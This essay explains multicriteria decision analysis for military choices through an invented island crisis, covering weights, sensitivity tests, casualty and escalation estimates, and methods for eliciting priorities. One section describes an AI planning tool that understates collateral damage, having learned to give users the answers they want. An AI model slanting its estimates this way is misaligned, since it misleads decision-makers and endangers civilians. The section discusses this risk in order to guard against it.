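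*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns that holding weights constant makes the ranking depend on the scoring scales. Parnell and Trainor trace this problem to the question analysts ask. "How important are deaths compared with allies?" has no mathematical meaning, because it doesn't specify how many of either. A weight covers a criterion's whole range, so it has to change when the range does, which people often forget. With the longer scale, the deaths weight should double relative to the other two, giving weights of roughly 0.79, 0.12 and 0.09. Air strikes then win again, by 77 to 71.

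Exchange rates avoid this problem because a rate such as fifteen deaths per percentage point means the same thing on any scale. A staff that redraws a scale can check its work by calculating the exchange rates before and after, since a change in the rates means that somebody's policy has changed.

### Testing many weights at once

A flip point tests one change at a time, starting from the staff's weights. A leader who doubts all those weights may prefer to give a rough answer and see what it rules out.

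The least precise useful answer about weights is a ranking of the criteria by importance. In Jalovaara's thesis, four groups of fighters each choose among seven tactics, which makes 2,401 combined plans. Ranking the three criteria cut these to between 7 and 18, depending on the order. Ranking takes very little of a commander's time, but the size of the reduction also depended on how the thesis scored the plans. Sorting them into three broad grades on each criterion left 59 plans, and sorting them into seven grades left three.

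In the island example, a ranking narrows the options much less. Suppose the leader says that the full range of deaths matters most, then the range of war risk, then the range of allies. This ranking is consistent with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, under which air strikes score highest, and with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, under which the blockade does. It eliminates only the ground assault, which was already dominated.

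Ranges for the exchange rates can settle more. If the leader says that a percentage point of war risk is worth 10 to 20 deaths and an ally 10 to 40, the blockade's advantages are worth at most 12 × 20 + 3 × 40 = 360 deaths. The blockade would cause 400 more deaths than air strikes, so air strikes are better at every rate she considers reasonable, and her advisers don't need more precise answers. If she raises the upper limit for a point of war risk to 30 deaths, the maximum becomes 480 and they have to ask her to narrow the range. *Preference Programming*, an overview of methods that accept incomplete answers, argues that they can outperform conventional analysis when questioning the decision-maker takes a lot of time or effort. That is presumably true of most heads of government.

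The most ambitious test needs no input from the leader. In *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998), the analyst goes through the possible sets of weights and reports the share for which each option comes first. With three criteria, every set of weights is a point in a triangle whose corners each put all the weight on one criterion. Air strikes come first in the area around the deaths corner. The boundary between this area and the blockade's crosses the two sides that meet at that corner, 40% of the way along one and 57% of the way along the other, so air strikes come first in 0.40 × 0.57, or 23%, of the triangle. The blockade comes first in the other 77%, and the raid never does.

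The 77% comes from counting every set of weights equally, which is itself a choice about priorities, so briefing it as "the blockade is right under most priorities" would be misleading. The average set gives each criterion a third of the weight, which in this example treats a percentage point of war risk as equivalent to 50 deaths and an ally as equivalent to 100. The staff's own rates were 15 and 23 deaths.

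The share also changes when nothing important has changed. Stretching the deaths scale to 2,000 cuts air strikes' share from 23% to 10%. A milder version of padding the list of criteria also lowers it. If the staff splits allies into two columns, say governments that send forces and governments that lend bases, and the options score the same on both, the share falls to 13%. Wall and MacKenzie make a related point with a fictional army choosing a radar. Equal weights on all six detailed measures make performance three times as important as availability, only because performance has three measures and availability has one.

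Even a little information from the leader changes the result a great deal. If the analyst counts only the weights that fit the leader's ranking of deaths first, war risk second and allies third, air strikes come out best for 56% of them. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, object to treating all the weights that fit a decision-maker's preferences as equally probable. They ask her to compare a few options she knows well, then give more probability to weights close to the ones that best explain her answers. This seems better than pretending to know nothing, but it only works if she has made some of these comparisons.

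Two other results from these methods are probably more useful to a leader than the share. The first is the typical set of weights that favours each option, which is about 0.68, 0.13 and 0.19 for air strikes and about 0.23, 0.39 and 0.38 for the blockade. An adviser can use these weights to explain who should prefer each plan. The second comes from *SMAA-2*, an extension that counts how often each option takes each place in the ranking. The raid never comes first, but it comes second under 89% of the weights, which might appeal to a cabinet that can't agree on its priorities.

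### Changing the answer without touching the weights

Suppose the leader looks at the exchange rates, decides that the staff undervalues peace, and sets her own weights at 0.50 for deaths, 0.30 for war risk and 0.20 for allies. These weights treat a percentage point of war risk as equal to 30 deaths and an ally as equal to 40. The blockade now scores highest at 58, followed by the next option at 54 and the raid at 53.5.

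An officer who still wants air strikes can make them the top-scoring option again by raising the estimate of the blockade's war risk from 4% to 8%, which lowers the blockade's total to 52. The display looks much the same as before because the leader's weights are unchanged and the blockade is still on the trade-off frontier. The officer can also leave the blockade off the list, in which case air strikes beat the raid by half a point.

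A staff should report flip points for the estimates as well as the weights. *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods* (1997) sets out a way to test both. With the leader's weights, the blockade's lead over air strikes is equivalent to 80 deaths, so it is easy to calculate how far an estimate can change before the recommendation reverses.

| Estimate for the blockade | Staff's figure | Air strikes win if it is |
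|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 600 | above 680 |
| Chance of a wider war | 4% | above 6.7% |
| Allies in support | 7 | below 5 |

These margins are narrow, and I doubt any intelligence service could reliably tell a 4% chance of war from a 7% chance. An honest mistake of that size would do as much damage as a deliberate one. The table also makes the recommendation of a blockade look more robust than it is, because each row changes one estimate and keeps the other two fixed. If the true figures were 640 deaths and a 5.5% chance of war, neither alone would reverse the recommendation, but together they would change it to air strikes.

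If the staff overstates war risk by three percentage points for all four plans, every total falls by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. A proportional error can change the ranking because it changes the gaps between plans. If the true number of deaths were 50% higher than estimated for every plan, air strikes would cause 300 deaths and the blockade 900, a gap of 600 instead of 400, and air strikes would win by 49 to 43. Even an increase of just over 20% would reverse the ranking.

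HM Treasury makes officials correct for this kind of habit. They must raise their estimates of cost and duration, and lower their estimates of benefits, by the average error in their organisation's past forecasts. A defence ministry could correct its estimates of deaths in the same way if it kept its old estimates and compared them with what happened. The correction would not work if an officer skewed the figures for only one plan.

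### When one AI system supplies everything

On a human staff, different people usually draft the plans, estimate the enemy's reaction and prepare the briefing. They may share a commander and a point of view, but slanting an estimate requires some of them to cooperate or at least stay silent. If one AI system generates the options, estimates their effects and draws the display, a single flaw can affect all three, and the display will still be internally consistent.

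Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such tools shape the decision before the human gets involved. One failure they consider plausible is a system that understates collateral damage because an accurate figure would complicate the mission. This could happen without bad intent, since a model can learn in training to produce the answers its users want. A leader who adjusted the weights on that system's display would be changing weights that were sound and leaving the damage estimate too low.

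*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives reasons to expect little from asking another AI model for a second opinion, though that is the easiest one to get. Spiro tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found that the errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. If three equally accurate forecasters have errors that correlate at 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%. At a correlation of 0.2, which is within the range Spiro cites for people, the reduction would be 53%.

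Some of that 0.77 is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. The models were also older ones, including GPT-4o, and worked from the question and a short background text, so the exact figure may not apply to current planning tools. But there is little evidence that better models solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI system for grading work and found that they made many of the same mistakes, even with each vendor's higher-tier models.

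People are a better check than a second model, provided they make their estimates before they see the machine's. In Spiro's data, a human crowd's combined forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model. The comparison is not fair, because the crowd consisted of keen amateurs and experts on a forecasting site who could follow the news. Still, it suggests that a separate human estimate can add information that a second model would not.

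Flip points make this check take less work, because nobody has to re-estimate all twelve figures in the island example. The leader's office can ask a group of intelligence analysts whether the blockade's chance of starting a wider war is above or below 7%. If they answer 3% and the tool's estimate is 8%, somebody has to explain the difference before the leader decides. If both estimates are 3%, she has a bit more reason to trust the blockade, though both may be based on the same faulty report.

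Independent estimates can't reveal a missing option, because people estimate the effects only of options already on the list. To find missing options, a second team should be given the objective and the available forces, but not the first team's plans, and look for the best plan under each of several very different priorities. A team asked what it would do if avoiding a wider war were all that mattered would probably propose a blockade within minutes. The same analysts should then estimate the effects of both teams' plans. Otherwise, a difference in how the teams forecast could look like a difference between their plans.

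The second team can also use the totals to work out what to look for. If the blockade is missing from the list and air strikes lead with 54 points, any plan with 600 deaths, seven allies and a war risk below 6.7% would beat them. If the team makes an honest search for such a plan and finds none, the leader can be more confident that the list is complete.

### Robust decision making for disputed estimates

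Advisers sometimes disagree about what the enemy will do, and checking can't resolve the disagreement. Weights can hide this. In Wall and MacKenzie's radar example, a model called SkyRay comes first, and it stays first through most of the changes they make to the weights of availability, performance and ease of use. Resistance to jamming has a weight of zero throughout those tests, which looks like a priority but depends on a forecast of what the enemy will do. When they suppose that the enemy will fit jammers to its bombers, the weights change and a different radar wins easily.

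*Robust decision making* deals with this by testing each option against many possible futures instead of one best guess. The analysts list what the advisers disagree about, calculate how every option does under each combination of their views, and look for the conditions in which a favoured option fails. They then try to change that option so that it fails less badly, and test it again. The goal is an option that does reasonably well across the futures, even if it is not the best in any likely one. The Australian submarine study by Turan and colleagues worked this way, testing its crewing strategies in 20,000 scenarios.

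Suppose the advisers on the island disagree about two things. Some think the rival's navy would challenge a blockade, raising its war risk to 12%. Some think the air strikes would hit populated areas and kill 500 people instead of 200. With the leader's weights, the totals are:

| Future | Air strikes | Raid | Blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff is right | 54 | 53.5 | 58 |
| The navy challenges the blockade | 54 | 53.5 | 46 |
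| The strikes kill 500 | 39 | 53.5 | 58 |
| Both | 39 | 53.5 | 46 |
| Largest regret | 19 | 4.5 | 8 |

*Regret* is the gap between an option's total and the best total available in the same future. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, and the maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. Here, both pick the raid. The raid is therefore the safest choice when the estimates are in doubt, even though no set of weights could put it first under the staff's estimates.

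This result is less solid than it looks, because nobody disputed the figures for the raid. If the table included a future in which the raid goes wrong and 700 people die, the raid's total in that future would be 38.5, its largest regret would be 19.5, and minimax regret would pick the blockade. Choosing which futures to list can therefore steer the decision, as can choosing which options to list. Jalovaara, who applies these rules to uncertain weights, notes that there is no general argument for which rule suits which situation and suggests using several together. Using either rule also involves a value judgment, because both guard against bad outcomes regardless of how likely they are.

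A leader who finds that too cautious can ask for one more flip point, this time for the probability that the navy challenges the blockade. The blockade scores 58 if the navy leaves it alone and 46 if the navy challenges it. As long as the chance of a challenge is below one in three, the blockade's average total stays above 54, the most that air strikes score in any of the four futures. Advisers who put that chance at 5% and advisers who put it at 25% should both recommend the blockade if they judge the options this way, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

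## Putting deaths, escalation and alliance damage on a scale

The calculations for the island began with twelve invented estimates, including 200 deaths from air strikes and a 4% chance that a blockade would lead to a wider war. A real staff would have to produce such figures itself, and it would have much better methods and records for some criteria than for others.

### Whose deaths count

A single figure for deaths adds together people whom most governments treat very differently. Suppose the totals for the island break down like this:

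| Option | Own troops | Enemy troops | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes | 5 | 75 | 120 | 200 |
| Raid | 90 | 290 | 20 | 400 |
| Blockade | 30 | 170 | 400 | 600 |

Air strikes cause the fewest deaths if everyone counts equally. If the staff leaves out enemy troops, the raid causes 110 deaths and air strikes cause 125. The raid also carries less risk of a wider war and keeps one more ally, so it would dominate air strikes, which the staff recommended, and air strikes would drop off the trade-off frontier. Forecasting can't resolve whether enemy troops should count, so the display should keep the three groups in separate columns and let the leader decide how to combine them.

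The law of war also limits civilian deaths by forbidding an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned on military AI, the International Committee of the Red Cross insists that people must make this judgment and that no technical indicator can replace it. An option that fails this test should be removed before leaders weigh the trade-offs, even if it would keep more allies.

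### Estimating civilian deaths before a strike

US forces estimate civilian harm with a five-level procedure set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01* (2009). The analyst looks up a radius for the weapon, based on how far it might miss and how far its effects reach, and measures that distance outward from the target. If no home, school or other protected object lies inside that area, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise it is "high", and the analyst moves to the next level, which uses more detailed information and puts more restrictions on the weapon, such as requiring a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. The fifth level is a casualty analysis. The Joint Chiefs still listed the procedure in a training syllabus in August 2026.

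A "low" estimate still allows for the possibility of deaths. The first three levels accept a risk of just under 10% that weapon fragments will seriously wound or kill a person standing in the open in summer clothing. The 10% threshold is a human choice, and a stricter one, such as 1%, could have been used. The restrictions at higher levels can increase the danger to the attacking force and make the mission more likely to fail.

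The Joint Chiefs warn commanders that the procedure for estimating collateral damage is "not an exact science". It leaves out weapons that malfunction, passing cars and people walking down the street. The 2015 version, *CJCSI 3160.01B*, also excludes secondary explosions, such as a hidden ammunition store blowing up. Most of these omissions make the estimate too low. Over a plan with 500 strikes, the errors would add up instead of averaging out, so a leader who sees "120 civilians" also needs a note listing what the figure leaves out.

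HM Treasury's method of correcting estimates by past errors would help here only if a defence ministry knew how many civilians its past strikes had killed. *The Uncounted* (2017), by Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal in The New York Times, investigated the US-led air war against the Islamic State in Iraq. According to Democracy Now! (2017), the coalition's data showed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157, while the reporters' investigation on the ground found them in one in five. The places they visited may have been worse than average, but even if the true rate was only one in 25, the coalition had missed more than four-fifths of the strikes that killed civilians. The New York Times later found that the military had dismissed many allegations of civilian deaths after hardly examining them.

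This evidence concerns counts made after strikes, so it doesn't directly measure the accuracy of the estimates made beforehand. But a ministry that relies on its own counts could wrongly conclude that its estimates were excellent. Low estimates would also undermine any limit a leader set, because a cut-off of ten expected deaths would then permit more than ten real ones. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon used numerical cut-offs for expected civilian casualties until it removed them from its doctrine in 2018.

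### Forecasts of American casualties in 1991

Forecasts of a government's own losses are easier to check. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects the many forecasts that officials and outside analysts made before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

| Forecaster | Americans killed | Killed or wounded |
|---|---|---|
| US Central Command medical staff | 7,000 | 20,000 |
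| Joshua Epstein, military analyst | 1,049 to 4,136 | 3,344 to 16,059 |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | 1,000 in the better case | 4,000 to 10,000 |
| Trevor Dupuy, military historian | – | 3,337 |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | under 1,000 | – |
| Actual combat losses | 148 | 615 |

The medical staff's figure for deaths was 47 times too high, though the size of the error depends on what counts as a war death. *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (The Dupuy Institute, 2016) reports that another 235 Americans died in non-hostile circumstances. Including them more than doubles the toll.

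The earliest forecasts may have been too high because the plan changed. They were probably based on a frontal attack, and President George H. W. Bush approved a larger flanking attack partly because of concern about casualties. If a leader changes the plan because of a forecast, nobody can check that forecast against what happened. But the change doesn't explain why, in mid-February 1991, long after Bush approved the new plan, the Army's personnel command still expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat.

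A better explanation may be the purpose of the figures. *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns* explains that before the Gulf War, planners estimated casualties mainly to work out what resources they would need. Someone ordering hospital beds should aim high, because having too many is a much smaller problem than having too few. But the same figure misleads a president who is deciding whether to fight. Aiming high also causes problems for planners. Anderson (2020), in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, found that the estimates led the Army to put medical supplies ahead of combat power.

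Anderson, a US Army major, concludes that planners should make more use of statistics from past wars, as Dupuy did. Dupuy's forecast was much better than the Army's, but it was still more than five times too high. Mearsheimer came closer by judging the quality of the two armies without a combat model. Epstein told The Seattle Times, for *Prophets And Losses* (1991), that his inputs were wrong, not his model. That distinction doesn't help a leader, because the inputs included how hard the Iraqis would fight, which was what everyone needed to know. One war can't show whether models or judgment work better in general.

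At least one forecast was dishonest. Edward Luttwak, a strategist, told the Senate that thousands of Americans would die in a ground invasion, but later admitted that this was not his real estimate. He wanted the military to rely on air power, and explained that as an advocate "you only make forecasts when they are conducive to your advocacy". Few advisers would admit this, which is a good reason to ask for estimates from people who don't mind which option is chosen.

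Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* defends outside forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War as useful despite their errors, because almost all of them correctly predicted a short war with far fewer American casualties than in Korea or Vietnam. That defence is fair when leaders are deciding whether to fight. But the forecasts were often wrong by a factor of five or more, so similar estimates would be less useful for choosing between air strikes and a blockade whose estimated deaths differ by a factor of three.

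Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Brookings' *Counting Casualties* estimated 100 to 5,000 American deaths and 2,000 to 50,000 deaths among Iraqi troops. Ranges this wide are nearly useless for ranking similar plans, but a leader who saw them would know how little the estimates could help with that choice.

### The chance of a wider war

To estimate the risk of escalation, staff can ask experts for probabilities, play out the crisis in a war game, or list increasingly severe steps and judge how far the enemy is likely to go.

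In a war game, people play each side and umpires decide what their moves achieve. Games are good for discovering reactions that nobody had considered. The Pentagon held one about Iraq in August 1990 that reportedly led to major changes in the plan. But games are a poor source of probabilities. If the war spreads in two games out of three, that doesn't establish a 67% chance of a wider war, because three games are very few and the players are not the enemy's leaders. It makes more sense for the experts to study the games before giving their estimates.

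Two experts who both put the chance of "a wider war" at 10% may have different events in mind, so it helps to divide escalation into rungs. For the island, the rungs might be firing on the blockading ships, attacks on bases in allied countries, attacks on the homeland, and the use of nuclear weapons. The numbers on the rungs only give their order, so a staff that averages them treats the step to nuclear weapons as no bigger than any other. The display should instead give the chance of reaching each rung and let the leader decide how bad each one is.

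The probabilities used in these comparisons may be unreliable. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked 1,894 officials from NATO countries and their partners to estimate the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. Two minutes of reading about this overconfidence improved the average score, but not enough to beat answering 50% every time.

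These were quick answers to survey questions, mostly about current facts, so a leader shouldn't conclude from them that an estimated 4% chance of war is really 30%. Professional analysts with more time have a mixed record. In two studies Friedman cites, 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts were too cautious, and 199 American judgments on nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved.

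Estimates of escalation are harder to check than estimates of deaths or alliance damage. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, point out that nobody can know what would have happened if a government had decided differently about going to war. A government also learns very little from one crisis about the risk of the option it chose. Even ten similar blockades without a wider war would be weak evidence that the risk each time was 4% rather than 12%, since the chance of ten peaceful outcomes would be 66% at the lower risk and 28% at the higher one.

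Experts also disagree. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the suspected house at 60%, and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later described it as "a 55-45 situation". A leader would want to ask about the disagreement but couldn't see it from that figure alone.

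Showing the range of expert opinion can greatly change the display. This table uses the weights the leader chose in the island example and changes only the estimates of war risk.

| Option | Single estimate | Total | Range of estimates | Range of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 4% | 58 | 1% to 10% | 49 to 62.5 |
| Air strikes | 16% | 54 | 11% to 20% | 48 to 61.5 |
| Raid | 11% | 53.5 | 6% to 18% | 43 to 61 |

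The ranges of totals overlap almost completely, but the experts may still agree on which option is better. A leader who sees only the ranges could reasonably miss this. An expert who is pessimistic about the blockade may be pessimistic about air strikes too. If every expert thinks air strikes are at least ten percentage points riskier, the blockade comes out ahead on every expert's figures. The staff should therefore report how far apart each expert places the options, as well as the overall range.

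### A scale for alliance damage

Alliance damage has no natural unit. When an objective is vague, Wall and MacKenzie advise analysts to keep asking the decision-maker "What do you mean by that?" until the answer is something they can measure or rate. For an ally, the answers might produce this scale:

| What the ally does | Leader's score |
|---|---|
| Supports the operation publicly and sends forces | 100 |
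| Supports it publicly but sends nothing | 85 |
| Stays silent and keeps its bases open | 70 |
| Refuses the use of its bases | 30 |
| Withdraws from the coalition | 10 |
| Suspends its defence treaty | 0 |

The left-hand column describes events, so two diplomats should be able to agree afterwards on which one happened. The scores are value judgments and should come from the leader. Here, she thinks losing the bases is a much bigger step than losing public support. If her staff had numbered the levels from one to six, all the steps would have been equal.

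Counting allies, as the island table does, loses most of this information. It treats a country that sends an aircraft carrier the same as one that sends a supportive statement. The blockade's seven allies might not include the one country whose airfields the government will need next year. A better display would name each important ally and rate it separately. Diplomats can also ask allied governments what they would do, which is rarely possible with an enemy. But asking may reveal the plan, and an ally may break its promise after the first pictures of dead civilians appear.

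### Overlap between the criteria

The island table lists deaths "if the war stays limited". Without that condition, a score could count deaths from a wider war twice. Suppose a wider war would kill 50,000 people. A staff that included them in expected deaths would get 0.84 × 200 + 0.16 × 50,000 = 8,168 for air strikes, and 2,576 for the blockade. Each percentage point of war risk would then add about 500 deaths to the first column. If the leader also gives weight to the war-risk column because she fears those 50,000 deaths, the additive score penalises air strikes twice for the same deaths.

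The staff can leave these deaths out of the first column, as in the island table, or include them and tell the leader to weight war risk only for its other harms, such as ruined cities. To catch double counting, Wall and MacKenzie suggest asking of each criterion, "Why is that there?" If two criteria get the same answer, one of them probably needs a narrower definition.

A different problem is dependence, where one criterion affects another. The Joint Chiefs warn in their 2009 instruction that harm to civilians can damage alliances. Losing allies may in turn make an enemy bolder. With the leader's weights, the blockade would still score 56 points to 54 for air strikes if it led to the loss of one ally. But if losing that ally also raised the risk of a wider war from 4% to 6%, the blockade's score would fall to 53, below that of air strikes.

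Even correct averages can hide whether risks tend to occur together. Two plans might each have a 10% chance of a wider war and a 10% chance that the coalition collapses. The chance of both is 1% if the events are unrelated, as in the first plan, but 10% if they always happen together, as in the second. An additive score based on these averages gives the plans the same total, although most leaders would fear the second much more because they would fight any wider war alone. A staff can show the difference by estimating all the criteria together for a few possible futures, such as one where the allies stay and one where they leave.

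### The objection that numbers give false precision

Many intelligence professionals would object to putting numbers on any of this. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, warns that numerical probabilities convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". Such critics worry that a president who reads "65%" will think the evidence is stronger than one who reads "likely", and so will be too ready to act.

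*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports two experiments with 407 national security officials. In the first, officials read about proposed operations, including a hostage rescue, with the chances described in words for some and in equivalent percentages for others. The percentages did not make officials more willing to act. In one group of 199, average support for the rescue was 4.5 out of 7 with percentages and 5.3 with words, and support for waiting for more information was about a point higher with percentages. In the other group, the overall effect on support was close to zero.

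In the second experiment, officials who estimated probabilities themselves gave more extreme answers in percentages than in words, and their error scores were 14% worse with percentages. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of this difference, which was not statistically significant among the better half. Friedman's larger study later found similar overconfidence in both formats. The case for numbers is therefore stronger for leaders reading estimates than for analysts writing them, and analysts probably need some training first.

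Verbal estimates can also mislead. Friedman et al. (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that a general who helped plan the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961 still regretted years later that he had not insisted on figures. He thought that people had misunderstood what the Joint Chiefs meant when they called the plan's chances "fair".

The experiments support telling a leader that the blockade has a 4% chance of causing a wider war, preferably with the range of expert opinion beside it. They offer much less support for showing the leader totals of 58 and 54. The officials judged one proposed operation at a time, and none saw a score that combined several uncertain estimates using weights someone had chosen.

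## Studies of how decision-makers state their priorities

The leader in the island example had weights of 0.50 for deaths, 0.30 for war risk and 0.20 for allies. Real leaders don't have such numbers ready, so someone has to get them by asking questions, which decision analysts call *elicitation*. Analysts use several methods, and the same person can end up with a different plan depending on the method.

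### Four ways to ask for weights

In *direct rating*, the analyst asks the leader to rate the importance of each criterion on any scale she likes, then divides each rating by the total. If she rates three criteria 5, 3 and 2, their weights are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

In *swing weighting*, the analyst asks the leader to compare the criteria by how much she values moving each from its worst level to its best. She imagines the worst plan the scales allow, with 1,000 deaths, a 20% chance of a wider war and no allies, and picks the criterion she would most like to move to its best level. That move gets 100 points, and she scores the others against it. If she gives 100 to avoiding all 1,000 deaths, 60 to removing the 20% war risk and 40 to gaining all ten allies, dividing by the total of 200 again gives weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

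The *Analytic Hierarchy Process* (AHP) compares criteria two at a time. The leader says which matters more and chooses a phrase for how much more, which corresponds to a number from 1 to 9. For example, she might call deaths "slightly more important" than war risk (3) and "strongly more important" than allies (5), and call war risk slightly more important than allies (3). These answers are not quite consistent, because the first and third imply that deaths matter 3 × 3 = 9 times as much as allies, not 5, so the software calculates compromise weights. With three criteria, it can multiply each criterion's ratios and take the cube root. This gives ∛(3 × 5) = 2.47 for deaths, ∛(⅓ × 3) = 1 for war risk and ∛(⅕ × ⅓) = 0.41 for allies. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10.

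An analyst can also work from a ranking alone. One common formula gives the criterion in place i out of n a weight of

wᵢ = (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n) / n.

When a decision-maker ranks three criteria, the top one gets a weight of (1 + ½ + ⅓)/3 = 0.61, and the others get 0.28 and 0.11. These are the averages of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. Ranking takes the least work of the methods studied. However, in *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2026), two Finnish air force commanders tried ranking and three other methods, and felt that direct rating and swing weighting described their priorities best.

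| Method | Weights (deaths, war risk, allies) | Air strikes | Blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 54 | 58 |
| Swing weighting | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 54 | 58 |
| AHP | 0.64, 0.26, 0.10 | 60 | 53 |
| Ranking alone | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 59 | 54 |

The leader ranked deaths first, war risk second and allies third every time, yet two of the methods favour the blockade and two favour air strikes. With AHP, the result can even depend on which numbers the leader's phrases stand for. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, also tried a scale with lower numbers, on which "slightly" means 1.5 and "strongly" means 2.33. On that scale, the leader's phrases would give weights of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21, and the blockade would win 59 to 53.

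### Asking without weights

A leader can instead set hard limits, such as the 500 deaths and 12% chance of a wider war that left only the raid. Limits are quick to state, and nobody can distort them by stretching a scale. But a plan estimated to cause 499 deaths passes and one estimated to cause 501 fails, even though the estimates are nowhere near that precise. Limits may also leave several plans or none. No plan for the island meets limits of 300 deaths and 10% war risk, so the leader would have to relax one of them, and the staff would again have to ask which matters more to her.

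An analyst can also ask her to choose between concrete outcomes. Suppose two imaginary plans keep the same allies, but one would cause 300 deaths and carry a 10% chance of a wider war, while the other would cause 500 deaths and carry a 5% chance. If she picks the first, she won't accept 200 more deaths to cut the risk by five percentage points, so she values a one-point cut at less than 40 deaths. If the analyst then lowers the second plan's toll to 400 and she switches to it, she values a one-point cut at more than 20 deaths. If she values an ally at 40 deaths, the choice between air strikes and the blockade changes when a one-point cut is worth about 23 deaths. The next pair should therefore test a rate close to 23, and the analyst can stop once it is clear which side of 23 she is on.

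The textbook version, *trade-off weighting*, is more demanding because the decision-maker must adjust one figure until two plans seem equally good. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had 373 people do this for every pair of criteria. Only 36 gave perfectly consistent answers, and all of them had said that every criterion mattered equally. Another 35 gave answers implying that a criterion they had chosen themselves, such as salary, was worth nothing. Choosing between two finished plans is probably easier, and it looks more like the decision a leader has to make.

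### How much the method matters

Those 373 people were among the 407 participants, mostly students, in an online experiment by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen. Each participant named three jobs they might take, picked two to five criteria for comparing them, and weighted the criteria by five methods in random order. The methods were direct rating, swing weighting, AHP, trade-off weighting and SMART, which works like swing weighting but starts by giving 10 points to the least important criterion.

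All five methods put the same job first for 69% of participants and disagreed for the other 31%. Some of that disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, since people might also have contradicted themselves if they had used the same method twice, which nobody did. But the methods also differed systematically. With AHP's usual scale, people gave their top criterion nearly four times the weight of their second, compared with between about 1.2 and 1.6 times with direct rating, swing weighting and trade-offs.

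This seems to be because people take their numbers from the method. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten. In AHP, they chose "strongly more important" about as often when it meant 2.33 as when it meant 5. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suspect that many people use numbers mainly to show the order of their priorities. If so, a leader who gives 100, 60 and 40 may mean little more than "first, second, third", and those numbers don't support the analyst's exchange rate of 30 deaths per percentage point.

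Participants were about equally satisfied with the results of all the methods, so asking them whether the results felt right would not have identified a best method either.

### Ranges and splitting

To avoid the range trap, people must adjust the weight on an attribute whenever that attribute's range changes. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little with both methods tested.

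Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) compares such studies on an index that is 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they don't adjust at all. Von Nitzsch and Weber's participants averaged 0.34. In Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), direct rating scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62 and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. Swing weighting is therefore much safer than direct rating, but a staff that lengthens its deaths scale, like the officer in the island example, still can't count on a leader to correct for it.

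Monat uses three cars priced between $15,900 and $16,100 to show how a badly chosen scale can produce absurd results. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7. If the price scale runs only from the cheapest of the three to the most expensive, the $200 difference covers the whole scale, and the cheapest car wins easily despite being worst or joint worst on everything else. Monat would set the ends of the scale at what the buyer considers a very good and a very bad price, and keep them fixed. There is little evidence yet that this leads to better decisions than careful swing weighting. But a defence staff could easily fix its scales before drafting any plans, so that adding a very poor plan to the list would not stretch them.

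The way a staff divides the criteria also affects the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives that the researchers had broken down into three, four, five or six criteria. People gave significantly more weight to objectives that were presented in more detail. This happened with several methods, though somewhat less when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole options. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, people may start by dividing the weight equally among the listed items and then adjust too little. An objective listed as two items would start with two shares.

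Pöyhönen (1998) warns in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* against applying this average to individuals. In a later experiment, splitting a criterion lowered its weight for some people and raised it for others. Splitting a criterion might therefore change a particular leader's weights, but an adviser can't know in advance in which direction.

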